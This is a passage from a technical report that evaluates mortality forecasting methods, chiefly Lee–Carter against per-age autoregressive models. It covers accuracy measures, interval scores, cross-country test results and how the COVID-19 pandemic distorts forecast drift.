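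The difference would matter to a pension system. One measure more relevant to pensions is the dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over divided by the number aged 20–64. With constant births and the death rates of 2002, a population would have 35.2 older people for every 100 of working age. The forecast above would give 34.4, because it has too many people surviving to 64 and too few beyond that.

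This ratio is not the one in the actual population, which also depends on births and migration. For the United States in 2000, the working paper gives a ratio of 0.35 from death rates alone and 0.21 from population counts. Using death rates alone isolates the effect of the mortality forecast. It also ignores errors in infant mortality, since these change the number of survivors at all later ages in the same proportion. (A broader version adds people under 20 to the numerator, because they also depend on workers.)

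Errors can cancel in the dependency ratio too, so a good result on any summary measure doesn't show that the forecast death rates are right.

Averaging signed errors to measure bias also lets positive and negative errors cancel. Shang and colleagues found that Lee and Miller's version of Lee–Carter had the least biased forecasts of death rates, but they attributed this mainly to such canceling across years.

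### Coverage, width and the interval score

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast intervals. If 90 percent intervals contain only 60 percent of outcomes, they are too narrow or in the wrong place. But intervals can have high coverage and still be too wide to be useful. An interval from 0 to 1 contains practically any death rate, so the working paper also reports the average width.

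If one model's intervals are narrower than another's and contain the observed death rate more often, they are better. Usually the narrower intervals contain it less often, so scoring them requires weighing coverage against width.

Scoring intervals only by how far their coverage is from the stated probability can favor intervals that are too wide. For 80 percent intervals, the deviation can reach 0.8 if they are too narrow but only 0.2 if they are too wide. In Shang and colleagues' results for men's life expectancy, Lee–Carter had an average deviation of 0.255, which is worse than the 0.2 a forecaster would get by always giving an interval from 0 to 200 years.

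The interval score combines width and coverage in one number. For an interval from L to U with a stated probability of 1 − α, it is

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval, and lower scores are better. For a 90 percent interval, α is 0.1, so each year by which the interval misses the outcome adds as much to the score as 20 years of width.

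For example, the working paper's Lee–Carter forecast from British data up to 1979 has a 90 percent interval of 69.83 to 78.25 years for life expectancy in 2003. The actual figure was 78.73, which is 0.48 years above the interval. The interval is 8.42 years wide, so its score is 8.42 + 20 × 0.48, or about 18. If the upper end had been a year higher, the interval would have contained the actual figure and scored 9.4.

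The factor 2/α keeps forecasters from improving their average score by making their intervals too wide or too narrow. For a 90 percent interval, the factor is 20. Raising the upper end by a small amount adds that amount to the score, but subtracts 20 times as much whenever the outcome lies above the interval. These effects balance when 5 percent of outcomes lie above it. The same holds at the lower end, so the interval with the best (lowest) average score leaves 5 percent of outcomes on each side.

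Like point forecasts, intervals can do well on one measure and fail on another. The same British test has these results for Lee–Carter's 90 percent intervals:

| Years ahead | Coverage for life expectancy | Coverage for dependency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 100% | 92% |
| 6–10 | 100% | 77% |
| 11–15 | 100% | 34% |
| 16 or more | 80% | 0% |

Coverage for individual death rates was 100 percent at ages 0–19 but only 32 percent at 65 and over. An average over all ages would hide this difference.

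### Lifespan disparity

Bohk-Ewald, Ebeling and Rau (2017), in *Lifespan Disparity as an Additional Indicator for Evaluating Mortality Forecasts*, proposed another way to find errors that life expectancy hides. Lifespan disparity describes how much the age at death varies. They measure it by the average number of life years lost at death:

e† = Σ (deaths at age a × remaining life expectancy at age a) / births

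A person who dies at an age when others can expect to live 20 more years has lost 20 years. Lifespan disparity is the average of these losses. Preventing early deaths reduces it, whereas moving all deaths to later ages can raise life expectancy with little effect on disparity.

They chose women in Italy, Japan and Denmark, whose life expectancy had been similar but whose disparity had developed differently. With data from four periods of 26 years, the earliest starting in 1950 and the latest in 1965, they made forecasts up to 2009. They used Lee–Carter and two models that let the age pattern of mortality decline change over time. One of these was a version of Lee–Carter that moves the fastest improvements toward older ages, and the other was Bohk-Ewald and Rau's own model, which forecasts rates of improvement. The average percentage errors for 1991–2009, based on data for 1965–1990, were:

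| Country | Life expectancy, Lee–Carter | Disparity, Lee–Carter | Disparity, shifting Lee–Carter | Disparity, Bohk-Ewald and Rau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Japan | 0.2 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| Denmark | 0.8 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |

For Japan, the life expectancy forecast was almost perfect, but Lee–Carter predicted that disparity would keep falling, and it leveled off. For Denmark, it predicted a rise in disparity, which instead fell sharply. Across all models and periods, the average error was about 1 percent for life expectancy and 4.6 percent for disparity. The 95 percent intervals for disparity contained only about 26 percent of outcomes.

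The percentages exaggerate the contrast, because life expectancy is about 80 years and disparity about 10. A 1 percent error in life expectancy is 0.8 years, while a 4.6 percent error in disparity is less than half a year. *A Validation Workflow for Mortality Forecasting* (Duerst, Schöley and Bohk-Ewald, 2023) also found, in a larger test, that the error for disparity was larger in percent but smaller in years. For Northern European women, Lee–Carter forecasts had an average percentage error of 4.2 percent for life expectancy and 8.6 percent for disparity, but the RMSEs were 3.5 and 1.5 years. These studies show that a model can predict life expectancy well while getting the distribution of deaths wrong, but they don't establish that disparity is harder to forecast.

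Bohk-Ewald and colleagues call their comparison of the three models preliminary because it covers only three countries. When they counted only the years after age 65, forecasts of disparity often had smaller percentage errors than forecasts of life expectancy, though Japan was a partial exception.

### Choosing a method by mortality regime

Duerst and colleagues' workflow tests whether a method suits a particular country. It fits the method to 30 years of data, forecasts the next 20, and moves both periods forward one year at a time. It then compares the errors in life expectancy and disparity with three features of the country's mortality, which they call its regime:

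- the average level during the forecast years
- the yearly change during the forecast years
- the difference between that change and the change in the 30 years before

Duerst and colleagues applied this to Lee–Carter forecasts for 24 countries, some starting as early as the eighteenth century. Forecasts that started between 1980 and 1997 were mostly accurate. Many that started between the late nineteenth century and about 1960 were poor, because mortality then changed quickly and irregularly. The researchers recommend Lee–Carter for rich countries with low mortality and steady trends.

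The workflow is hard to use for choosing a method in advance because all three features depend on the forecast years, which the forecaster has not seen. The link between errors and trend changes is also largely arithmetic. If life expectancy rose by 0.2 years annually in the past and rises by 0.4 in the future, any method that continues the old trend will give a forecast that is four years too low after 20 years. Duerst and colleagues tested only Lee–Carter, so their results do not show that another method would have been better in the difficult periods.

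### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison of factor and per-age forecasts needs the same countries, ages and years of data for both methods. Shang and colleagues found an average error in men's life expectancy of 0.63 years with the original Lee–Carter method and 0.24 years with Lee and Miller's version. But Lee and Miller's version starts the data in 1950, adjusts the index to match life expectancy instead of deaths, and begins the forecast from observed rates, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these three changes.

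Both methods should also start from the same kind of rates, either observed rates or an average of recent years. Otherwise a one-year test mainly measures the jump-off error. Results ten or twenty years ahead better show how well each method forecasts the trend.

The comparison of forecast intervals should also be fair. Per-age models should include the correlations between shocks at different ages before they are scored on intervals for life expectancy, and factor models should include age-specific noise before they are scored on intervals for single ages.

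Results should be available by age and horizon for several forecast origins, since neither method is likely to be more accurate in every case. Small differences in the averages may mean little. Shang and colleagues did no significance tests because their countries and years were not a random sample. Counting the countries in which each method does better is a useful check, but the results from 16 countries are not independent, because an influenza season or a medical advance can affect many countries at once.

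## Have factor models forecast better than one model per age?

In direct tests, factor models have not been consistently more accurate than separate models for each age. In a comparison of 16 countries, each approach had the smaller error in eight. One or two years ahead, Lee–Carter does worse unless forecasters correct its jump-off error. The forecast intervals differ much more than the point forecasts. Lee–Carter's intervals are often too narrow at ages 65 and over, and the per-age models' intervals are often too wide.

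### Short-term forecasts and the starting point

In 1997 Bell compared many methods on the death rates of white American men and women, using data from 1940 to 1991 and forecasting from 1981 onward. According to *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates*, a random walk with drift for each age beat every curve-fitting and principal-component method he tried, though Lee–Carter with its jump-off error corrected came close. Bell measured errors across all ages, not in life expectancy.

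Bell attributed part of Lee–Carter's problem to the error from approximating death rates with a single component. He suggested keeping the other components in the forecast and holding them at their last values. Keeping all of them makes the forecast start from the last observed death rates, which is equivalent to the jump-off correction.

The earlier estimates for Americans aged 70–74, a compression error of 0.042 and a typical yearly shock of 0.016, show why the correction matters so much in the short term. If the two are unrelated, the typical forecast errors are:

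| Years ahead | Shocks only | Shocks and compression error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.045 | 181% |
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 30% |
| 50 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 7% |

When both methods start from the observed rates, their forecasts differ only in slope. In the example with three age groups, the largest difference in slope was 0.017 per decade, at ages 40–44. Ordinary shocks over ten years move even the fairly steady death rate at ages 70–74 by about 5 percent, so it is hard to tell the two methods apart with a ten-year test.

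Kedem, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *Forecasting mortality rates via density ratio modeling*, found a much larger gap one year ahead. They used US death rates from 1970 to 2001 to forecast 2002, with a separate autoregression for each age from 1 to 84 and one for everyone aged 85 and over. Each model had only about 32 past errors, too few to describe the distribution of future shocks well. They therefore combined the errors of five neighboring ages, on the assumption that

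g_k(z) = exp(α_k + β_k·z²) · g(z)

Here g is the distribution of errors at the middle age of the five, and g_k is the distribution at age k. Normal distributions centered on zero always fit this formula, because they differ only in spread. Combining the errors makes the forecast intervals more reliable but barely affects the point forecasts, since the errors at each age average about zero. The test of point forecast accuracy is therefore essentially a comparison of separate autoregressions with Lee–Carter.

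Kedem and colleagues give squared errors that add up across age bands. Dividing by the number of ages and taking the square root gives these typical errors in the death rate:

| Ages | Separate autoregressions | Lee–Carter |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| 31–50 | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| 51–70 | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 71 and over | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| All | 3.5% | 5.9% |

About 85 percent of the gap in squared error comes from ages 31–50. At other ages the two methods were close. At age 50, Lee–Carter's forecast was 11 percent too low after one year, far too much for an error in the trend to explain. The likely cause is jump-off error, which Kedem and colleagues do not mention correcting.

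In forecasts two years ahead, the overall errors were 4.6 percent for the autoregressions and 6.8 percent for Lee–Carter, but Lee–Carter was more accurate at ages 1–30. The one-year test covers only 2002, so it is weak evidence about the methods in general.

### Two corrected models in 16 countries

Denton, Feaver and Spencer fitted their per-age models to Canadian data for 1926–2000 and forecast life expectancy at birth and at ages 65 and 80. Their forecasts were close to Lee–Carter's, but the Canada Pension Plan's official forecasts differed from both. They did not test how well either method would have forecast in the past.

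Javier Meseguer did so in *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates*, the Social Security working paper of 2008. He used a simplified version of their model, based on r, the percentage by which the death rate falls in a year:

r(x,t) = c_x + φ_x·r(x,t − 1) + e(x,t)

The forecasts take four steps:

1. Fit this equation to each of the 21 age groups separately.
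2. Calculate the variances and covariances of the past errors across ages.
3. Draw random shocks with the same variances and covariances, and use them to simulate a future path for all 21 death rates.
4. Repeat this 20,000 times. The median path is the point forecast, and the 5th and 95th percentiles form the 90 percent interval.

The autoregression adds little to a random walk with drift if its coefficient φ is small. In the US data for 1959–2002, the yearly change in the log death rate at ages 70–74 has a correlation of only −0.18 with the previous year's change. An extra fall of 3 percent in one year would reduce the next year's expected fall by about half a percentage point and would have almost no effect on the year after that.

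Meseguer's Lee–Carter forecasts also start from the observed death rates, so jump-off error does not distort the comparison. He replaced the average age profile with the last observed rates and then adjusted the index to match each year's total deaths. Both models used each country's entire record, including wars and epidemics.

The covariances in the second step are hard to estimate from short records. The first US forecasts used data for 1959–1979, which leave 19 past errors at each age, fewer than the 21 age groups. As a result, some combinations of death rates have no uncertainty in the simulations.

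### Nearly equal point forecasts

The table compares the two models over all forecast horizons. Each ratio is the RMSE of the per-age model divided by that of Lee–Carter, so a ratio below 1 means the per-age model had the smaller error. The averages are geometric means over the 16 countries.

| Measure | Countries where the per-age model was better | Average ratio | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
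| Death rates at all ages | 8 | 1.01 | 0.90 (France) | 1.22 (Austria) |
| Life expectancy at birth | 9 | 1.02 | 0.57 (France) | 1.45 (Netherlands) |
| Dependency ratio | 8 | 1.01 | 0.89 (Spain) | 1.24 (United States) |
| Dependency ratio including under-20s | 11 | 0.97 | 0.82 (France) | 1.19 (United States) |

Because Meseguer measured errors in raw death rates, ages 65 and over account for at least 97 percent of the squared error in every country, so the first row mostly reflects errors at those ages. The per-age model was more accurate in 11 countries at ages 0–19 and in seven at ages 20–64.

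The two models' errors in forecasting life expectancy sometimes differed widely. In France, the per-age model reduced the RMSE from 1.2 years to 0.7. It raised the RMSE from 0.45 years to 0.66 in the Netherlands and from 0.32 to 0.45 in the United States. (One sentence in the working paper can be read as saying that the per-age model did better in all three countries, but the paper's table shows that it did worse in the Netherlands and the United States.) The gap was similar for death rates at ages 0–19, where the per-age model's errors were 0.62 times the factor model's in France and 1.52 times in the United States. Infant mortality probably explains most of this gap, because infants have by far the highest death rate in that age range.

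Forecast errors differed more between countries than between models. In Sweden and the United Kingdom, both models had an RMSE of about two years, roughly three times that of the less accurate model in the Netherlands. In the Netherlands, using the mean of the Lee–Carter simulations instead of their median increased the error in life expectancy by 54 percent, more than the 45 percent increase from switching to the per-age model.

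### Errors that both models share

The two models usually erred in the same direction. In 14 countries, at least 70 percent of each model's forecasts of life expectancy were too low. In most countries, every forecast for 16 or more years ahead was too low. In those countries, both models generally overpredicted death rates at ages 65 and over.

Japan and the United States were the exceptions. A separate random walk with drift, fitted to the US data for 1959–1979 and extended to 2002, shows what went wrong in the American forecasts:

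| Age | Yearly change in log death rate, 1959–1979 | Yearly change, 1979–2002 | Error in forecast death rate for 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.036 | −0.028 | 17% too low |
| 15–19 | +0.003 | −0.016 | 56% too high |
| 70–74 | −0.012 | −0.011 | 2% too low |
| 85–89 | −0.014 | −0.004 | 19% too low |

Mortality at ages 85–89 almost stopped falling, while teenage mortality, which had been rising, began to fall. Averaging across ages would not have helped predict either change, because a mortality index estimated from the same 21 years reflects the same past trends, and a fixed age pattern extends them in much the same proportions.

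### Horizon and population size

Lee–Carter had an advantage in forecasting life expectancy over short horizons, which disappeared at longer ones. The number of countries in which it was more accurate was:

| Measure | 1–5 years ahead | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death rates at all ages | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 13 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Dependency ratio | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
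| Dependency ratio including under-20s | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

For death rates one to five years ahead, the per-age model was better in ten countries, in line with Bell's result for the United States. Lee–Carter did better on life expectancy over the same horizon, but in ten of the 16 countries the two models' errors were within 10 percent of each other. The last column is the most relevant to a pension forecast several decades ahead, and there Lee–Carter did better only about as often as the per-age model, or less often.

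In the working paper's results, Lee–Carter did better against the per-age model in small countries than in large ones, though the paper does not analyze population size. Six countries had fewer than ten million people each in 2000: Austria, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Lee–Carter forecast death rates more accurately in five of them, and the average ratio across the six was 1.08. Among the ten larger countries, the per-age model was more accurate in seven, and the average ratio across the ten was 0.97.

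This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which averaging over ages helped most in small populations, but it is not strong evidence. If size made no difference, Lee–Carter's eight wins would still include at least five of the six small countries about 6 percent of the time. The cutoff of ten million people was also chosen after the results were known. For life expectancy, Lee–Carter won in only four of the six small countries.

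### Intervals for death rates

Lee–Carter's 90 percent intervals contained fewer than 80 percent of the observed death rates at ages 65 and over in 14 of the 16 countries. The per-age intervals did so in only three, but they were wider everywhere, by as much as a factor of 11. These are some of the results for that age range:

| Country | Coverage, Lee–Carter | Coverage, per-age model | Per-age width as a multiple of Lee–Carter's |
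|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 24% | 100% | 10.2 |
| Austria | 33% | 55% | 4.1 |
| Japan | 38% | 95% | 5.1 |
| Finland | 55% | 97% | 11.1 |
| United States | 76% | 83% | 1.4 |
| Netherlands | 93% | 100% | 4.5 |
| France | 100% | 100% | 1.6 |

At ages 0–19 the order reverses. The per-age intervals were 20 to 62 percent narrower across the 16 countries, yet their coverage exceeded 90 percent in 13 countries, compared with 12 for Lee–Carter. Lee–Carter can be expected to produce wider intervals than needed at these ages because it ties the size of the shocks at each age to the speed of the decline.

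The per-age model also overstates the effect of noise on long forecasts, though less than the random walk discussed earlier. Noise with a variance of v² should add 2v² to the variance of a 20-year forecast error, but the random walk adds 40v². An autoregression captures part of the reversal that follows an unusually high or low rate, so it adds about 14v².

Death rates are noisiest where few people are alive at the oldest ages. For ages 65 and over, the per-age models' intervals were 9 to 11 times as wide as Lee–Carter's in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, but at most 1.6 times as wide in France, Germany and the United States. Population size cannot be the only reason, because the intervals were only about 4 times as wide in Austria and Switzerland, which also have small populations. The Nordic records are also among the longest, and their early decades contain large fluctuations.

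The length of the record affected both models. Only the Austrian, German, Japanese and American data begin after the Second World War. Average coverage over all ages was:

| Data | Lee–Carter | Per-age model |
|---|---|---|
| Four postwar records | 57% | 69% |
| Twelve longer records | 82% | 95% |

The per-age model had higher coverage in both groups. But in the longer records, some of that coverage comes from shocks such as wars and the 1918 influenza, which widened the intervals and did not recur during the test period. Using only recent data would narrow the intervals from either model and probably lower their coverage.

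### Intervals for life expectancy and pensions

For life expectancy, both models usually gave intervals that were too wide. In most countries, the intervals contained every outcome, even at the longest horizons. In France, the average Lee–Carter interval was ten years wide, although the typical error of the point forecast was 1.2 years. Austria and Germany were exceptions for both models, and the per-age model did worse in both countries. In Austria, its intervals contained only 25 percent of the outcomes, compared with 72 percent for Lee–Carter's, which were nearly twice as wide.

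These results reveal little about individual ages. In Japan, Lee–Carter's intervals contained 36 percent of the observed death rates but every observed life expectancy.

The two methods differed most on the dependency ratio. Lee–Carter's intervals contained fewer than 60 percent of the outcomes in eight countries, while the per-age intervals contained more than 90 percent in all but Austria and Germany. At horizons of 16 years or more, Lee–Carter's intervals contained none of the outcomes in five countries. For the ratio that includes under-20s, they contained none in eight countries.

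Meseguer considered the dependency ratios more relevant to a public pension system than life expectancy or the individual death rates. Because Lee–Carter often understated the uncertainty in these ratios, he concluded that a cautious forecaster would favor the per-age model. His argument is about the forecast intervals, as the two models' point forecasts were about equally good.

The interval score supports him in some countries. In the United Kingdom, the Lee–Carter intervals for the dependency ratio had an average width of 5.8 older people per 100 of working age and contained 42 percent of the outcomes. The per-age intervals had an average width of 9.0 and contained every outcome, so their score was 9.0. The score adds 20 times the distance of each miss to the width, so Lee–Carter could match 9.0 only if the outcomes outside its intervals missed them by less than 0.3 on average. Its point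 forecasts were typically off by 3.7, so Lee–Carter almost certainly scored worse.

In the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, both models' intervals contained every outcome, but Lee–Carter's were 27 to 48 percent narrower, so it scored better. In France and the United States, coverage was again equal, but the per-age models' intervals were 17 and 8 percent narrower, respectively.

Meseguer's Lee–Carter intervals leave out the uncertainty in the drift. With the British data up to 1979, including it would make a 20-year interval only about 7 percent wider, far too little to correct its coverage. In the United States, where the first test had only 21 years of data, the interval would be 41 percent wider. The intervals also leave out lasting shocks that affect older and younger people differently, which probably matters more because these shocks change the dependency ratio directly.

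### Models in which each age depends on a few others

A forecaster can also link ages without reducing them all to one index. In the quasi-vector autoregression that Denton, Feaver and Spencer proposed, the change in the death rate at each age depends on its own past changes and on past changes in an index calculated from all ages. With 21 age groups and one lag, this model has 42 lag coefficients, compared with 441 in a full vector autoregression. It resembles the economic forecasts that combine a series' own past with a factor.

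Li and Lu's sparse vector autoregression links neighboring ages instead. Each death rate depends on last year's rates at the same age and at the ages just below it, and the other coefficients are zero. For 111 single years of age, the model needs 333 coefficients, three per age, compared with 12,321 in the full model. The ages just below are a natural choice because people who are 70 this year were 69 last year, so a generation's unusually high mortality moves up the age range as its members grow older. Li and Lu also restrict the coefficients so that death rates at different ages cannot drift apart indefinitely.

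Guibert, Lopez and Piette let the data determine which ages matter. They model the yearly changes with a vector autoregression and add a penalty for large coefficients to the usual sum of squared errors. In its simplest form, such a method minimizes

Σ e² + λ·Σ |φ|

where the second sum runs over all the lag coefficients. If λ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As λ increases, more coefficients become exactly zero, and only the links that reduce the errors enough to justify their penalty remain. The forecaster usually chooses λ by testing several values on data that the model has not used.

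These models can improve point forecasts only if past changes at one age help predict later changes at another. In the working paper's US data, changes at ages 65–69 and 70–74 in the same year have a correlation of 0.84. But the correlation between last year's change at 65–69 and this year's change at 70–74 is only −0.17, which could easily be due to chance with 42 pairs of years. A lag coefficient linking these two groups would therefore add almost nothing to the point forecast. The joint shocks in Denton, Feaver and Spencer's model already capture the link within the same year.

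Five-year age groups are a poor test of Li and Lu's idea, however. It takes five years for everyone aged 65–69 to move into the next group, so the rate in one group and the rate in the next group a year later mostly describe different people. With single years of age, last year's rate at 69 and this year's rate at 70 describe nearly the same people, but there are fewer deaths at each age, so the rates vary more by chance.

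## How accurate have Lee–Carter forecasts been since 1992?

Lee and Carter's 1992 forecast of US life expectancy stayed close to the outcome for about 20 years, but was about 1.5 years too high by 2019 and 2 years too high in 2024. The forecasts of death rates at single ages became inaccurate much sooner. In most tests on earlier periods, by contrast, life expectancy rose faster than the method predicted.

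### The 1992 forecast and the outcome

For the method's thirtieth anniversary, Basellini and colleagues evaluated the original forecast against three decades of US data. The rough comparison below covers life expectancy. The forecast started from about 75.5 years in 1989 and reached 84.3 in 2050 and 86.05 in 2065. *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections* (Waldron, 2005) gives enough detail to estimate about 81.8 for 2030. The forecasts below come from a smooth curve through these four points, so they could be off by 0.1 or 0.2 years. The actual figures are from the National Center for Health Statistics, which publishes the official US life tables.

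| Year | Forecast | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 77.4 | 76.8 | +0.6 |
| 2010 | 78.9 | 78.7 | +0.2 |
| 2019 | 80.3 | 78.8 | +1.5 |
| 2021 | 80.6 | 76.4 | +4.2 |
| 2024 | 81.0 | 79.0 | +2.0 |

The gap in 2000 is about as large as the jump-off error in 1989, so the forecast trend between those years was nearly right. The method forecast the gain in life expectancy from 1989 to 1997 well, and that gain was nearly twice what the Social Security Administration's actuaries had projected.

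With the published drift and shocks, and allowing for error in the drift, the 95 percent interval for life expectancy in 2021 had a lower end of about 77 years. Actual life expectancy that year was below the interval. In 2019 and 2024 it was inside the interval, but on the low side.

The forecast was less accurate for individual ages. By 2002 the index should have reached −15.8. Combining this with Lee and Carter's published age profile and sensitivities gives these death rates per 1,000 person-years, next to the observed rates from the Social Security working paper:

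| Age | Forecast for 2002 | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 10% too low |
| 5–9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 14% too low |
| 15–19 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 19% too low |
| 30–34 | 0.74 | 1.13 | 34% too low |
| 50–54 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 2% too high |
| 65–69 | 19.7 | 18.3 | 8% too high |
| 80–84 | 68 | 71 | 5% too low |

Life expectancy hides most of this, because few people die in their early thirties and the error at 65–69 works in the other direction.

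Part of the error at young adult ages comes from the jump-off error in 1989. Even with that corrected, the model's forecasts were less accurate after 2013, according to an update to *The Lee-Carter Model*.

### Forecasts from earlier starting points

One forecast is a small sample, so Lee and Miller (2001), in *Evaluating the performance of the lee-carter method for forecasting mortality*, calculated what the method would have predicted at many earlier dates. The method tended to underpredict gains in life expectancy, but every forecast that started in 1945 or later came within two years of the actual life expectancy in 1998.

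The 95 percent intervals were too wide up to 40 years ahead and too narrow beyond 50. These errors offset each other in the average, so the intervals contained the actual life expectancy 97 percent of the time overall. This is roughly what would happen if yearly shocks partly reverse and the long-run trend occasionally changes, neither of which the random walk accounts for.

The official US projections were worse over the same period. Waldron lists how far the forecasts of the Social Security Trustees, who oversee the pension system's finances, were from the actual life expectancy at birth in 2000. A minus sign means the forecast was too low:

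| Year of forecast | Men (years) | Women (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | −2.6 | −3.9 |
| 1966 | −3.7 | −3.0 |
| 1974 | −5.0 | −2.5 |
| 1980 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| 1990 | −1.4 | +0.5 |

The demographer Jay Olshansky found that the Trustees kept extending the recent pace of decline. Death rates at ages 65 and over fell by 0.24 percent a year in 1954–1968, 1.78 percent in 1968–1982 and 0.47 percent in 1982–2000. The Trustees' forecasts of the 1970s continued the slow decline of the 1950s and 1960s, and those of the early 1980s continued the fast one. Olshansky concluded that the fault lay in extrapolation itself rather than in the length of the periods used. The demographer John Wilmoth thought forecasters reacted too much to short-term fluctuations. Lee and Carter averaged the drift over many decades, so one slow or fast decade had less influence.

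Lee and Miller concluded that official projections had systematically underpredicted since 1950. Waldron objects that this depends on giving every decade equal weight, because after 1980 the errors were much smaller and no longer all in the same direction. (They also cover a much shorter horizon, so some of the improvement was inevitable.)

The Trustees' later errors for men and women partly cancel, as do those in Lee–Carter forecasts. In *Convergence in male and female life expectancy*, Seligman, Greenberg and Tuljapurkar compared life expectancy forecasts with trends since 1990 in rich countries. Forecasts for both sexes together were accurate, but those for men were significantly too low and those for women somewhat too high. For men, the first component still explained most of the variation and the index still fell at a constant rate. The model's assumptions therefore held, but the forecasts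 for men were wrong because progress was faster than before.

Other early evaluations also found that the method underestimated the decline in mortality. Liu and Yu (2011), in *Assessing and extending the Lee-Carter model for long-term mortality prediction*, point out that these studies had at most ten years of new data, which might be too few to distinguish a flaw in the model from chance. They therefore ran the method repeatedly on older data from countries including Sweden, Canada and the United Kingdom, and found evidence that the trend in men's mortality had changed during the twentieth century.

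When the British government's actuaries compared a variant of Lee–Carter with their own method, which moves death rates toward targets chosen by experts, their own method did better. According to Waldron, it did better because it could allow for the generations born between 1925 and 1945, whose mortality had fallen unusually fast.

### The ages with the fastest decline

In the first half of the twentieth century, death rates fell fastest among infants and children, largely because fewer died of infectious diseases. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* cites Lee and Miller's finding that death rates in several industrialized countries now fall faster among the elderly than among the young. *Managing Mortality and Aging Risks with a Time-Varying Lee–Carter Model* describes the same shift in data for 15 countries from 1950 to 2019.

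Lee and Carter estimated b from 1933–1987, when the old pattern was still strong. With their values, infant mortality falls by 3.3 percent a year and mortality at ages 65–69 by 1.1 percent. According to the National Center for Health Statistics, infant deaths fell from 6.9 per 1,000 births in 2000 to 5.6 in 2019, or 1.1 percent a year, while the death rate at ages 65–74 fell by 1.6 percent a year. The forecast had infant mortality falling three times as fast as mortality among people in their late sixties, but it fell more slowly.

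The error for infants therefore keeps growing. For 2023, the 1992 parameters imply 3.1 infant deaths per 1,000, but the actual figure was 5.6. No forecast of the index k can correct this, because a slower decline in k would bring the infant forecast closer to the actual rate but make the forecast for ages 65–69 worse.

The shift also helps explain why the method usually underpredicted life expectancy. Halving the 2002 US infant death rate would save 3.5 lives per 1,000 births, and each child saved would gain about 77 years, which adds just under 0.3 years to life expectancy. A 10 percent fall in death rates at all ages from 65 up adds about twice as much. If b is too high for children and too low for the old, the forecast puts much of the fall in death rates at ages where it adds little to life expectancy.

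Two expert panels that advised the Social Security Trustees in 1999 and 2003 recommended assuming slower declines in death rates at young ages than the historical average. They based their rates of decline for older ages on data from 1950 onward, when death rates fell more evenly across ages. Later models let b change over time.

### The slowdown in the United States

The US age-adjusted death rate combines all ages, using a fixed age distribution so that population aging does not affect it. It fell by 1.5 percent a year between 2000 and 2010 but by only 0.5 percent a year between 2010 and 2019. This slowdown is why the 1992 life expectancy forecast was nearly right in 2010 but 1.5 years too high in 2019.

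The update to *The Lee-Carter Model* attributes part of the change to an unexpected rise in mortality at working ages from around 2010. Drug overdoses were a major cause, and the long decline in deaths from heart disease also slowed. In 2019, Americans aged 25–34 died at a rate of about 1.3 per 1,000, while the 1992 forecast implies a rate of about 0.5.

During the overdose epidemic, as during the AIDS epidemic, a single index could not reproduce a rise in death rates among young adults and a fall at 65–74 in the same years. Separate models for each age would have allowed both, but only after the rise had begun. A random walk with drift fitted to data up to 1989 would not have predicted the overdose epidemic either.

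### What the pandemic did to the drift

Liu and Yu criticize the usual estimate of the drift because it depends only on the first and last values of the index, so one abnormal end year can distort it, as the Dutch famine did. The choice of estimate matters even when the end years are ordinary. Wilmoth calculated that US death rates at 65 and over fell by an average of 0.73 percent a year over 1900–2000 based on the two end years, and by 0.84 percent based on a line fitted to the whole century. The end-year figure is lower because progress was slow in the years just before 2000.

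COVID-19 was a much larger disturbance. The logarithm of the age-adjusted death rate can stand in for the mortality index. The next table starts the data in 1980, when the rate was 10.39 per 1,000, and ends them in different years:

| Last year of data | Rate per 1,000 | Drift per year | Forecast for 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.15 | −0.96% | 5.6 |
| 2020 | 8.35 | −0.55% | 7.3 |
| 2021 | 8.80 | −0.41% | 8.0 |
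| 2024 | 7.22 | −0.83% | 6.1 |

A forecast of the 2045 death rate would be 43 percent higher if it used data up to 2021 instead of data up to 2019. The forecast using data up to 2021 would even be higher than the actual rate in 2024.

The shock enters the forecast twice. Suppose the last value of the index is δ above its earlier trend, and there are n years between the first and last observations. The forecast then starts δ too high. The drift is also too high by δ/n, which adds hδ/n after h years. The total error in the log death rate is

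δ·(1 + h/n)

In 2021 the log rate was 0.226 above its 1980–2019 trend. With n = 41 and h = 24, the log error is 0.226 × 1.585 = 0.36, or 43 percent. The wrong starting point causes nearly two thirds of the log error. A longer series reduces the effect on the drift but does not correct the starting point.

The pandemic also makes the intervals far too wide. The standard deviation of yearly changes in the log rate was about 0.8 percent in 2010–2019, and including the years up to 2024 raises it to 5.7 percent. Shocks are permanent in a random walk, so an interval of two standard deviations would extend about 36 percent either side of a ten-year forecast on the log scale, compared with 5 percent using the 2010–2019 figure. But most of the rise in 2020 and 2021 had reversed by 2024, and the random walk includes both the rise and the recovery as separate permanent shocks.

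### Forecasting after the pandemic

The simplest remedy is to end the data in 2019. That was reasonable in 2021, but it now discards five years of data, including evidence on whether mortality has returned to its old path. The US rate in 2024 was about 6 percent above the 1980–2019 trend. Some of that gap may be a lasting effect of the pandemic, and some is probably the slowdown that began around 2010.

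Forecasters can instead keep the pandemic years and give each a dummy variable, as Lee and Carter did for the 1918 influenza. This works well once normal years follow. If the pandemic year is the last in the data, the forecaster still has to decide what the index would have been without the pandemic.

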